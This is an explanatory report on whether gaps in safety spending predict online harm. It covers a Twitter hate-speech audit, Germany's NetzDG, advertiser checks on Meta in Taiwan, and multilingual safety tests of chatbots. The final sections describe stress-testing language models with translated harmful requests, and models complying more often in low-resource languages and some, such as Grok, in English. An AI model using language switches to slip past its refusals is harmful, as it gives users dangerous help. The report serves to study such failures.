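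A second weakness is that the staffing figures are newer than the tweets, which are from September 2022. Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October and cut its staff, and X published its first moderator counts a year later. Nobody outside the company knows how it divided its moderators among languages in 2022, and the ranking can change quickly. Portuguese, for example, fell from 41 moderators to 5 within about a year. The timing also means the comparison can't count as a forecast, however strong the correlation.

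The change of owner also affected the outcome, since it fell within the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mostly to the old moderation team, which stayed for about a month. They also checked whether Musk's reinstatement of suspended accounts had brought hateful tweets back, and found that it affected 69 tweets in their data, none of them hateful.

A comparison of countries does not support the prediction either. The researchers drew further samples from four countries where English was the main language on Twitter. Hateful tweets disappeared most often in India (19%), followed by the United States (15%), Kenya (10%) and Nigeria (8%). The two African countries fit the expected pattern, but India does not. Only about a quarter of users gave a location that the researchers could place, so these samples are less representative than the samples drawn by language.

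### Why the gap did not show

Twitter hardly treated hateful tweets differently from others. Tweets also disappear when users delete them or Twitter suspends accounts for spam, so removal rates alone don't show how much Twitter acted against hate speech. Across the eight languages, a hateful tweet was only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to disappear than a comparable tweet without hate, and the difference could be zero. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted hate speech and 8.2% of those who had not.

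Twitter could remove content when it tried. In a model that included all the content categories, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content was 17 points more likely, while hate was about as likely to disappear as neutral tweets. Suspensions account for almost all of the difference. Bots explain only part of it, since most of the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for signs of automated accounts.

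The company's later figures show a similar priority. X suspended about 11.6 million accounts from October 2023 to March 2024. Of these, 97% were suspended for spam and platform manipulation, and 714 accounts were suspended for hateful conduct. Software carried out 95% of the suspensions, so they depended little on how many moderators spoke each language.

Arabic's high rank is a side effect of this. The table compares the share of users Twitter suspended in each group. The last column shows the percentage-point difference in removal between a hateful tweet and a comparable one in the same language, adjusted for features such as the account's age and number of followers.

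| Language | Suspended, posted hate | Suspended, others | Extra removal of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8.2% | 5.0% | +1 |
| English | 12.1% | 10.6% | +6 |
| French | 9.4% | 3.7% | +4 |
| Portuguese | 3.1% | 2.7% | −3 |
| Spanish | 6.2% | 2.1% | +4 |
| Arabic | 12.0% | 27.3% | −8 |

Twitter suspended more than a quarter of all Arabic accounts in the sample, but only 12% of those that had posted hate. Arabic tweets disappeared so often that a removal rate of 22% is not evidence that Twitter handled hate speech well. After adjusting for this, Arabic falls from second place to last.

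Using the adjusted figures raises the rank correlation with staffing to about 0.5, in the predicted direction but still well short of 0.89. The correlation is also unstable, falling to about 0.2 in the third of the data where the researchers could also adjust for scams and adult content. None of the differences between individual languages is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The adjusted figures are a reason not to treat the near-zero result as proof that staffing made no difference, but they don't establish that it made one.

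Twitter also did not concentrate on the worst tweets. Of 60 tweets that threatened or called for violence against a group, 12 (20%) disappeared, the same share as for other hate speech. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared no more often than those on which they disagreed. Hateful tweets that quickly attracted likes and replies were, if anything, less likely to disappear than those that drew no attention. Germany's Network Enforcement Act then required large platforms to remove illegal posts, but it seems to have made no difference, since German had the second-lowest removal rate of the eight languages.

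Twitter could have protected users by demoting hateful tweets instead of deleting them. The researchers checked for this and found that violent hate received no less engagement than comparable tweets. But they measured engagement only for the first ten minutes, likely before much demotion took effect. This limitation would matter more if the study were repeated today, because X limited the reach of about 476,000 posts for hateful conduct in the five months to March 2024 and removed about 3,600.

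### What the reported moderators could have prevented

To find out what the staffing gap could do if Twitter used its moderators well, Tonneau and colleagues simulated a better process. A classifier scores every tweet in a language. The system multiplies the score by a measure of early engagement, so that the tweets most likely to be hateful and widely seen come first. Moderators then work down the list until their shift ends, and three of them check each tweet, at 100 tweets an hour for eight hours. The share of tweets they reach is

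share reviewed = moderators × 100 × 8 ÷ (3 × tweets per day)

The study uses X's 2023 counts and assumes that 31% of moderators' work concerns hate speech, the share the company reported for 2024. This gives about 25 moderators and 6,700 reviews for roughly 1.3 million German tweets a day, and fewer than 4 moderators and about 1,000 reviews for roughly 12 million Arabic tweets a day.

The table also shows the accuracy of the best public classifier in each language, measured by average precision. This score would be 1 if the classifier ranked every hateful tweet above every non-hateful tweet. Random ranking would score about the share of tweets that are hateful, which is well below 0.01.

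| Language | Moderators for hate speech | Share of tweets reviewed | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 25 | 0.5% | 0.12 |
| English | 711 | 0.4% | 0.11 |
| French | 16 | 0.15% | 0.31 |
| Portuguese | 13 | 0.03% | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 6 | 0.01% | 0.28 |
| Arabic | 4 | 0.01% | 0.08 |

The simulation estimates the share of early engagement with hateful tweets, a proxy for exposure, that prompt removal would have prevented. This share averages 24.5% across the six languages. There are meaningful reductions in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese, the same split as in the staffing figures.

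Reviewing a small number of tweets can still have an effect because engagement is very unequal. Two-thirds of hateful tweets received no reaction in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of the engagement. This helps most in French, where fewer than 4% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement. The French classifier is also the most accurate of the six, so 16 moderators can achieve a lot.

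Good classifiers can't replace moderators. The classifiers for Spanish and Portuguese rank hate speech better than those for English and German, but X has hardly any Spanish or Portuguese moderators to read the top-ranked tweets. Arabic has neither a good classifier nor many moderators. The Turkish classifier scores only 0.02, about four times what a random order would achieve, and X reports no moderators for Turkish. The Indonesian classifier scores 0.08.

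All these scores come from public tools, mainly Google's Perspective API, because Twitter's own classifiers are secret. Those classifiers may have been better or worse. GPT-5.1, a newer language model, caught most hateful tweets but also wrongly flagged far too many others. Among the highest-scoring tweets, the most common false positives were insults that attacked no protected group, and even the trained annotators agreed only moderately on which insults counted as hate speech.

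The simulation measures prevented engagement and the audit measures missing tweets, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Even so, they point to a clear reason why the staffing gap failed to predict removal. The simulated moderators look for hate speech and start with the tweets that will reach the most people. At Twitter, removal did not depend on how severe a tweet was or how many people it reached. Extra German or English moderators could have better protected users of those languages, but only if the company had directed them to this work, as a forecast based on staff numbers assumes.

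### What equal protection would cost

Preventing 80% of the exposure to hate speech in all eight languages would take about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. If one person instead of three checked each tweet, the cost would fall to 2.6% of revenue. Removing 80% of all hateful tweets, including those that nobody reacts to, would cost about twice as much as preventing 80% of exposure.

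Moderating the languages that European regulators care about most would cost much less. English would cost about 1.3% of revenue, while the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. German would cost about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine under German law at the time. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persisted because of how Twitter used its money, not because moderating it was technically impossible. Their estimates cover only moderators' wages, not managers, training or software. They also assume that moderators act soon after a tweet appears, which would be hard to do around the clock.

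English makes up about half the tweets in the eight languages but only a sixth of the total cost. French and German together cost 0.8% of revenue. The other five languages cost 5.8% of revenue, mainly because the Arabic and Turkish classifiers are so poor that people would have to read far more tweets to find the hateful ones. The cost is this high despite much lower assumed wages, such as $4.53 an hour for Arabic against $20 for English. Even if X hired as many moderators per tweet for Arabic as for English, Arabic speakers would have weaker protection.

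## Two laws that raised protection in one place

A law that raises protection in one place on a known date allows a better test of what extra protection achieves than comparing languages does. Arabic and German tweets, for instance, differ in spam and politics as well as in the number of moderators, so comparing them can't show the effect of extra protection. With a law, researchers can compare the same place before and after the change, and check whether other places changed in the same way. Germany passed such a law against online hatred in 2017, and Taiwan and Singapore later made platforms check the identity of advertisers.

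### The German law

More than 1.3 million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016, and attacks on refugees rose sharply. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, first asked social media companies to act voluntarily. He decided they were not taking users' complaints seriously enough, and parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) in September 2017. It became law in October, and its fines took effect on 1 January 2018.

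The law applied to platforms with more than two million registered users in Germany. Once a user reported a clearly illegal post, the platform had 24 hours to remove it, and a platform that systematically failed risked a fine of up to €50 million. Platforms also had to provide a special reporting button and publish figures twice a year. Platforms usually checked a reported post against their own rules first and could delete it worldwide if it broke those rules. If it broke only German criminal law, they blocked it for users in Germany.

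The law made neglect expensive but let companies decide how to respond, without setting a budget or a number of moderators. Studies of it therefore measure the effect of pressure to moderate, not of a known amount of spending.

### Milder posts

For *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (2024), Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz collected 811,332 tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". Google's Perspective software gave each tweet a score from 0 to 1, roughly the share of people who would find it rude or disrespectful. The researchers compared the users most likely to be affected by the law with other users, before and after the law.

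Toxicity scores fell by 19% of the previous average, relative to everyone else, among the quarter of users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic. That is roughly the difference between demanding that "refugee scum" leave Germany and demanding that "these refugees" leave. The fall was about 5% among followers of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD).

The 5% figure is probably more reliable. The researchers chose the most toxic users by their scores before the law, and people chosen for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average afterwards, whether or not a law changes. Comparing users by whether they follow the AfD avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on past scores. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite an earlier study that used Austria for comparison and also found a small effect, a drop of about 2.5% in hateful tweets on migration and religion.

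Nobody knows how many of the removals were correct. In 2020 the German government reported that it lacked the data to judge the quality of platforms' decisions, according to the University of Mannheim's *Data-driven Analysis of Hate Speech on German Twitter*.

### Fewer attacks on refugees

The same researchers also measured injuries and property damage, using a list of 10,080 anti-refugee incidents that two German non-profits compiled for 2016 to 2019. About three-quarters of the incidents came from police data. Most were attacks on refugees' homes, and 1,693 were assaults. No platform took part in the counting, so the figures avoid detection bias.

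If online hatred contributed to these attacks, the law should have made the most difference in towns where many people saw such material. The researchers estimated this exposure from the share of inhabitants who had interacted with the AfD's Facebook page, and they treated these users as followers. They located 34,389 of them in 4,466 municipalities. The average municipality had three per 10,000 inhabitants.

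After the law, attacks fell by about 1% more for each standard deviation of exposure, which is the typical distance of a town from the average. If attacks fell from 100 to 60 in a group of towns with average exposure, they would fall from 100 to about 59.4 in a group one standard deviation above the average. The drop from 100 to 60 could have many causes, so the study attributes only the extra 0.6 to the law. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because most towns had no attacks in most quarters and a percentage change is hard to define when a count is usually zero.

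This comparison is valid only if attacks would have followed the same trend in both groups of towns without the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues support that assumption by showing that the trends were similar in the seven quarters before it. But other events could still have separated the groups at the same time, and two are obvious candidates:

- **The end of the refugee crisis.** Attacks might have faded fastest where they had been most common. But arrivals had slowed more than a year before the law, and adjusting for the number of refugees in each town made no difference.
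- **The election of September 2017.** The AfD entered parliament a few days before the "after" period began. If the result had calmed the far right, attacks should have fallen in towns with many AfD voters. They rose there relative to other towns, and fell only where the party had many followers online.

The study considerably narrows the alternative explanations, but a change that affected only the AfD's online audience, such as a new way of ranking posts on Facebook, could still explain the result.

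The 1% can't be turned into a national total, because the method compares towns with each other and can't detect any benefit they all shared. To estimate the national effect, the researchers compared Germany with a weighted mix of 21 other countries whose rate of hate crime had matched Germany's before the law. They estimated that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes a year afterwards, counting attacks on all groups. Lithuania, an unlikely match for Germany, made up 55% of the mix, but the result held without it. The same method found no clear effect on homicides, which the law should not have changed.

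The law apparently made attacks harder to organise without improving attitudes towards refugees. In a large household survey, the attitudes of social media users did not improve between 2016 and 2018 compared with those of non-users. The law's effect was twice as large on attacks by groups as on attacks by one person, which fits the idea that attackers were finding each other online. That evidence is thin, since the researchers knew the number of attackers in only 9% of cases.

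Stronger moderation may have reduced freedom of expression. An expert index ranked Germany third for freedom of expression in 2016 and seventeenth in 2020, although nobody has shown that the law caused the fall. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) suggest using language models to soften hateful posts instead of removing them, so that moderation distorts debate less.

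### Why most hateful German tweets stayed up

These findings and the Twitter audit by Tonneau and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict. In the audit, only 16% of hateful German tweets disappeared within five months, a lower share than in most other languages.

The law required action only on posts that users reported, while the audit used a random sample of tweets, including ones that hardly anyone saw. In 2018 Twitter received almost 500,000 reports under the law and removed at least 50,000 tweets. The audit's figures imply roughly 1.2 million hateful German tweets a year. If the volume was similar in 2018, the removals covered about 4% of hateful German tweets. The audit could reliably detect only large differences between languages, so it would have missed an effect of that size.

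The two studies also differ in that the German study measures a change over time, while the audit compares languages at one moment, four years later. For instance, the law could have raised the German removal rate from 12% to 16% and still left it below the English rate. The audit may also have counted tweets that Twitter blocked only in Germany as still online.

A removal rate also leaves out hateful posts that people decide not to write. The German study includes this effect but can't separate it from deletion, because it used only tweets that were still online when the researchers collected them. Its scores would fall whether Twitter deleted the worst tweets or users toned down their language.

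The pressure on companies may also have weakened by 2022. Tonneau and colleagues point out that a penalty changes behaviour only if someone enforces it, and that enforcement has lagged. The law seems to have reduced harm a little but left most hateful content online.

### Identity checks in Taiwan and Singapore

Checking advertisers' identities is a simpler form of protection than moderation. A person has needed only an account to place most advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, and opening one takes a name, a birthdate and an email address or phone number. A fraudster banned by Meta can sign up again under another name. Reuters described the effects of stricter checks in a December 2025 investigation, republished by Carrier Management, that drew on internal Meta documents from the previous four years.

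Taiwan first ordered platforms to verify financial advertisers in 2023. Meta asked for more time, and its efforts didn't satisfy the regulators. Taiwan then passed a broader fraud law that required checks on all advertisers and took effect on 31 July 2024 (Ministry of Digital Affairs, 2024). Meta staff wrote that the company faced a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. They calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta hurried to comply.

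In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements by as much as 29% in Taiwan and Singapore, which had a similar requirement. The Taiwanese government reports a much larger fall:

| Advertisements detected per week in Taiwan | Peak in 2024 | June 2026 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk financial and investment | 77,484 | 388 | 99% |
| Impersonation | 38,139 | 670 | 98% |

These figures, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, cover two types of fraud and start from the worst week, so some decline was likely anyway. Taiwan also built a website where citizens could report advertisements and an AI system to scan them. The 29% is therefore a better estimate of the effect of identity checks alone, because the government's figures reflect the whole campaign. Taiwan continued enforcement after Meta complied, fining the company about $500,000 in mid-2025 over 23 cases in which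 it had not disclosed who paid for an advertisement (Taipei Times, 2025).

Counts of detected advertisements can also mislead when a company knows how officials search. In Japan, Meta staff identified the words and celebrity names that people used to find scams in its public library of advertisements. They repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. One aim was to make problem advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Afterward, their searches found no scams for four days in a row, and Japan didn't require verification. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that this was misleading, saying the company also removed the advertisements from its platforms.

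### Where AI comes in

Meta's software auctions each advertising space and favours advertisements that match the user's interests, so someone who clicks on one scam is likely to see more. A November 2025 report included in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* cites an internal estimate that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day.

Other software estimates how likely an advertiser is to be a fraudster. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if this software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. Suspects below that level could keep advertising but had to pay more in the auction. Such a high cut-off lets many scammers through. OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) classifies the result as an AI incident.

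Fraudsters use AI too. The Japanese scams included celebrity product endorsements faked with AI. Consultants working for Meta found that Chinese fraudsters also used AI to produce false identity papers, which could weaken the checks that Taiwan introduced. When a Reuters reporter placed test advertisements promising an impossible return of 10% a week, Meta's systems offered to improve them with AI.

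### How blocked advertisements moved

Many fraudsters advertise in several countries at once. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its software showed the same ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had selected. A document from March 2025 recorded that "revenue was redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and added, "This would go for harm as well." This is displacement, in which harm moves to a less protected place after protection rises elsewhere.

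According to the documents that Reuters quotes, Meta recovered much of the lost revenue, but the documents don't give the size of the effect. An invented example shows why the size matters. Suppose fraudsters show 1,000 scam advertisements in each of three countries, and checks in Taiwan block 29% of the advertisements there. In the last column, 80% of the blocked advertisements reappear in the other two countries.

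| | Before | After, with no displacement | After, with 80% displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,000 | 710 | 710 |
| Country A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,116 |
| Country B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,116 |
| Total | 3,000 | 2,710 | 2,942 |

Displacement doesn't change Taiwan's gain, but it reduces the worldwide benefit from about 10% to 2%. People in countries A and B see 12% more scams, even though Meta has cut nothing there.

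Displacement can also lead researchers to overestimate a law's benefit. Someone who used country A to estimate what would have happened in Taiwan without the checks would find that scams were 36% lower in Taiwan, instead of 29%, because the law had increased scams in country A. If the same 232 displaced advertisements were spread over 50 countries, each would receive about five more, too few for anyone outside Meta to notice.

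One analysis by Meta staff concluded that if the company required verification in only one country rather than globally, fraudsters would "shift their harm to other countries." Briefing notes prepared for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in those countries might then crack down as well. Reuters couldn't establish whether he saw the notes.

### The price of checking everyone

According to the documents, Meta could introduce full verification in any country in less than six weeks. It estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%, because it would have to turn away unverified advertisers. Based on its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, that loss would be up to $7.9 billion a year. Meta was earning about $7 billion a year from the scam advertisements it considered riskiest.

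Meta decided to adopt universal checks only where the law required them. In October 2024, executives also presented Zuckerberg with a plan to focus action against scams on countries where Meta feared regulation was near. Meta's choice of where to spend on protection therefore depended partly on the threat of regulation, as well as on how many people were losing money. According to a document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was limited for part of 2025 to actions costing no more than 0.15% of revenue. Stone said this figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

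He also said the documents gave a "selective view" and that Meta had no policy of acting only when forced. He said verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside more effective tools. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by half in a year, but that is weak evidence that scams fell. In 2023, Meta's own staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, so some users may have stopped reporting.

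Meta's treatment of Chinese advertisers allows another before-and-after comparison, because the company raised protection and then lowered it. Facebook is banned in China, but Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on Meta advertisements aimed at people abroad. About 19% of this money went to advertisements for scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team and began accepting new Chinese advertising agencies again, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including China.

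The rise and fall are strong evidence that protection matters, even though the figures include gambling and pornography as well as fraud. However, a map of investment gaps based only on how well Meta protected each country's users would not have shown the source of the danger. Meta's weak controls were on sellers in China, while the victims were in places such as Taiwan, Canada and the United States.

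### Meta's checks in 2026

Meta has since partly changed course. In March 2026, it announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70% (Meta, 2026). The share had been 55% in 2024, according to The Media Leader. Meta said the checks would cover the riskiest categories and that the other 10% would come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop. It also introduced AI systems to detect people impersonating celebrities.

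The remaining 10% is a large exception. Meta's revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, almost all of it from advertising, so unverified advertisers could still spend about $20 billion a year. That is nearly three times what Meta had been earning from the riskiest scams, so protection depends heavily on how well Meta recognises low-risk businesses. The 10% is also a share of revenue rather than of advertisers. In November 2026, Meta's policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan said that 50% of advertisers were verified, according to Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026). Both figures can be right if most unverified advertisers are small.

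Meta has also kept adding rules country by country. In India, its verification rules cover only ads for securities and investments (Meta, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Advertisers Targeting Users in India*, 2025). In Thailand, it checks advertisers it considers risky, including those running global campaigns that reach the country (Hyde-Carter, *Verification and Transparency Requirements for Select Advertisers Delivering Ads to Thailand*, 2025). In Poland, it introduced verification in August 2026 after a request for a €250 million fine (iMagazine, *Wniosek o miliardową karę i nagły zwrot*, 2026).

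On 3 December 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act, which applies across the EU. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), describes millions of deceptive advertisements that people in the EU had seen billions of times. Some used AI-made images of public figures recommending investments. The announcement suggests advertiser verification as one remedy. Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million scam advertisements in the previous year, according to Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026).

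A final ruling could bring a fine of up to 6% of annual revenue, a maximum of at least $12 billion. By Meta's earlier estimates, worldwide verification would cost less than the maximum fine even in its first year, about $11.6 billion at 2025 revenue. Meta complied in Taiwan because of a similar calculation.

### Fraud moves more easily than violence

The German law's benefits were probably confined to Germany, and the law probably didn't shift violence to other countries. A group that wants to attack a refugee home in its own town won't go to Austria instead just because Facebook moderates less strictly there. People could have taken their hateful posts to smaller platforms that the law didn't cover. There is little sign that most users moved, since the number of people using the covered platforms in Germany rose by about 8% relative to other sites and countries. But that figure can't show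 whether the few people most likely to commit violence moved.

Fraudsters don't care where their victims live, and Meta's software finds new victims automatically. Gaps in protection should therefore predict fraud better than they predict local violence. If one country introduces checks, scams should increase in unprotected countries that the same advertisers target, even if their own protections don't change. By contrast, better moderation elsewhere would not have increased incitement in Assam or Ethiopia.

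The information needed for such a forecast is also easier to get, because a law requiring advertiser checks is public before it takes effect, while moderation budgets are secret. A forecaster still has to consider how much money people have, since scammers have little to gain in a country with few savings, even if it has no checks. Meta's staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States, one of the richest countries.

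Nobody outside Meta has yet tested such a forecast. Researchers could use the new Polish checks to test it by counting scam advertisements in nearby countries before and after August 2026. They would need a count that Meta's staff can't influence in advance. The test would also have to happen soon, because the worldwide expansion of verification will make the effect of one country's rules harder to isolate.

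## Safety tests of language models across languages

Scams and hate speech differ from one country to the next, which makes it hard to compare how well a platform protects its users in each. Chatbot safety is easier to compare across languages because researchers can send a model the same harmful requests in each one. The share of these requests that the model answers instead of refusing is its harmful response rate. If gaps in safety spending predict where chatbots are unsafe, this rate should be highest in the languages that get the least safety work.

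### How a test runs

Most tests start from a list of requests in English, such as requests for help with theft or fraud. People or software translate the list, and the researchers send every version to the model. A judge then labels each answer safe or harmful. The judge is usually a second language model, because a large test can produce more than a million answers. The researchers check a sample of its labels by hand.

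The first tests, in 2023, found large gaps between languages. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, complied with as many as 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and less than 15% in high-resource ones, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that ChatGPT and three other models were all much less safe outside English. The table gives the share of harmless answers for three of the four, as reproduced in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025).

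| | English | Bengali | Average of ten languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 99.0% | 62.6% | 85.6% | 62.6% |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 89.7% | 78.1% | 82.2% | 70.1% |
| Vicuna (open model) | 94.0% | 18.4% | 69.3% | 18.4% |

ChatGPT's harmful response rate was 1% in English and 37% in Bengali. Its average rate across languages was the lowest of the three models, but PaLM-2's highest rate in any language was lower than ChatGPT's.

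### Why English training might carry over

Multilingual models link words across languages, so training a model to refuse requests in English could teach it to refuse requests with the same meaning in any language.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026), Oppong and colleagues tested whether a model's refusal signal, an internal marker, from one language influences refusals in another. The signals from English and Belarusian influenced refusals in many languages, but those from Bashkir and Tajik, in which the model was much less safe, had little or no effect in any language.

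*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training only in English did not make models safe in other languages, even against the same types of harm. Safety carried over better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. A language with no safety budget of its own may therefore get some protection from safety work in a better-funded related language, and a list of budgets by language would not show this.

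Safety training in a neglected language may achieve less than expected. *The Language Barrier* (2024) tested safety training in five high-resource languages and five low-resource ones, including Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. According to the summary in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), the training often helped more in the high-resource languages. A model trained on little Igbo text may be too weak in the language to recognise a harmful request. If so, companies would have to spend more on Igbo than on French to achieve the same protection, starting with ordinary Igbo text for training.

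### Where the safety work goes

No AI lab is known to publish its safety spending by language. The best substitutes are data on which languages researchers study and which languages companies say they test their models in.

Yong and colleagues collected papers on language model safety from the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. From 2020 to 2024, 169 of 218 papers (78%) covered only English. The yearly gap between the number of English-only papers and the number of all others grew from 5 to 83, although the English-only share was slightly lower in 2024 (77%) than overall. Researchers studied Chinese, the second most common language, about a tenth as often as English. The only paper that covered Afrikaans also covered about 30 other languages. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

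These figures measure published research, not company budgets, and the search covered only papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. But companies' reports show a similar gap. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 highly ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

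The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, also acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely happens outside English. When it does, it covers only a handful of high-resource languages.

The number of languages a company tests can differ greatly from the number it trains for safety. Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1 combine seven languages. The Chinese company DeepSeek translated its safety test into 50 languages for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), with 9,330 questions in all, or about 187 per language. It classified any language in which the model scored below 60 points as high-risk. Such testing can reveal a safety gap, but closing it requires further spending.

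### A test with 1.9 million answers

Zhang and colleagues, at Stanford University, ran one of the largest comparisons. They tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at four randomness settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration received 315 requests, ten times each, in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. The requests came from MultiJail, a dataset introduced in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023).

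OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judged the answers. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time. The last column of the table shows the number of configurations that were less safe in English than in any other language.

| Models | Configurations | Harmful response rate, all languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
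| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok (xAI) | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

Most of these were small, cheap models, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and all are older than the best models of late 2026.

A harmful response rate mixes several causes. The model may be weak at refusing, the request may be unusually hard to recognise as harmful, or the translation may be bad. To separate them, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. For request *i*, configuration *j* and language *L*, the chance of a safe answer is

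P(safe) = σ(αᵢ × [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe that model is in this language than in English |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | Extra difficulty of the language, the same for every request |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this request in this language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

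The function σ turns the result into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, and large positive numbers approach 100%. For English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose α = 2, θ = 1 and β = 0. In English, the chance of a safe answer is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is somewhat weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.3) and the language is somewhat harder (γ = 0.2), the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. If this request is also harder in Swahili than the language alone would explain (τ = 0.5), the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%.

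The last factor, τ, shows the expected disadvantage for the languages with the least data. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, 44% of requests were harder for models to handle safely in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share ranged from 17% to 27%. The largest values of τ were more common for requests about physical acts, such as theft, than for requests about discrimination.

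Models also answered less consistently in low-resource languages, refusing a request on one run and complying on the next. Testing each question only once is therefore least reliable in these languages, which also have the fewest reliable results.

### Models that were least safe in English

Twenty-two configurations were least safe in English, which contradicts a simple forecast from investment gaps. Across its 16 configurations, Grok gave harmful answers to an average of 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Its English rate was high enough to make English the least safe language in the whole dataset.

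Many of the 22 configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't independent evidence. With only one setting counted per model, 6 of 16 models were least safe in English, which is nearly the same share. Zhang and colleagues also repeated the test with different requests from the dataset behind *All Languages Matter*. The number of configurations that were least safe in English was again 22, this time out of 53. Eight of these were GPT configurations, none of which had shown this pattern in the first test.

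Misunderstood requests don't fully explain why Grok seemed safer in other languages than in English. Only 2.2% of its answers showed a failure to understand. After correcting for these, its rate of unsafe answers was still 6 to 9 percentage points higher in English than in each low-resource language.

Nobody has established the cause. The requests were written in English and may work best in the original. Or, if a company does little to make its model refuse harmful requests, the model may be little safer in English than in other languages. That could explain Grok's results but not DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek had one of the lowest harmful response rates.

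The choice of model mattered more than the choice of language. Grok's safest language was Bengali, but its average rate there, 12.3%, was still higher than the overall rate of any configuration from the other four companies. Someone who knew only that Bengali gets less safety work than English could not have predicted this difference.

### Predicting answers in an untested language

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts results that were not used to fit it. They measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen safe answer higher than a randomly chosen harmful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

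The full model reached an AUC of 0.94 on a random fifth of the results held out for testing. A prediction based only on each language's average rate reached 0.53, barely better than guessing. A forecast based only on spending by language could at best recover those averages, so it would be no more accurate. It might do better with separate spending figures for each company.

They then hid one whole language at a time, and the full model's AUC was 0.875. Methods that relied on earlier results in the hidden language did no better than chance, but the full model could still use what it had learned from the other languages about how safe each configuration was and how hard each request was. The AUC therefore shows that the model usually ranked individual answers correctly, but not that it could predict which language would be the least safe.

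The full statistical model did less well when the researchers hid all of one company's language models, as if the company were new. It scored 0.834, worse than the 0.863 from simply looking up how other companies' models had handled the same request in the same language.

The hidden answers came from the same round of testing as the others, so none of these tests was a forecast. None of the tests included a measure of investment either.

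### Tests in which English was safest

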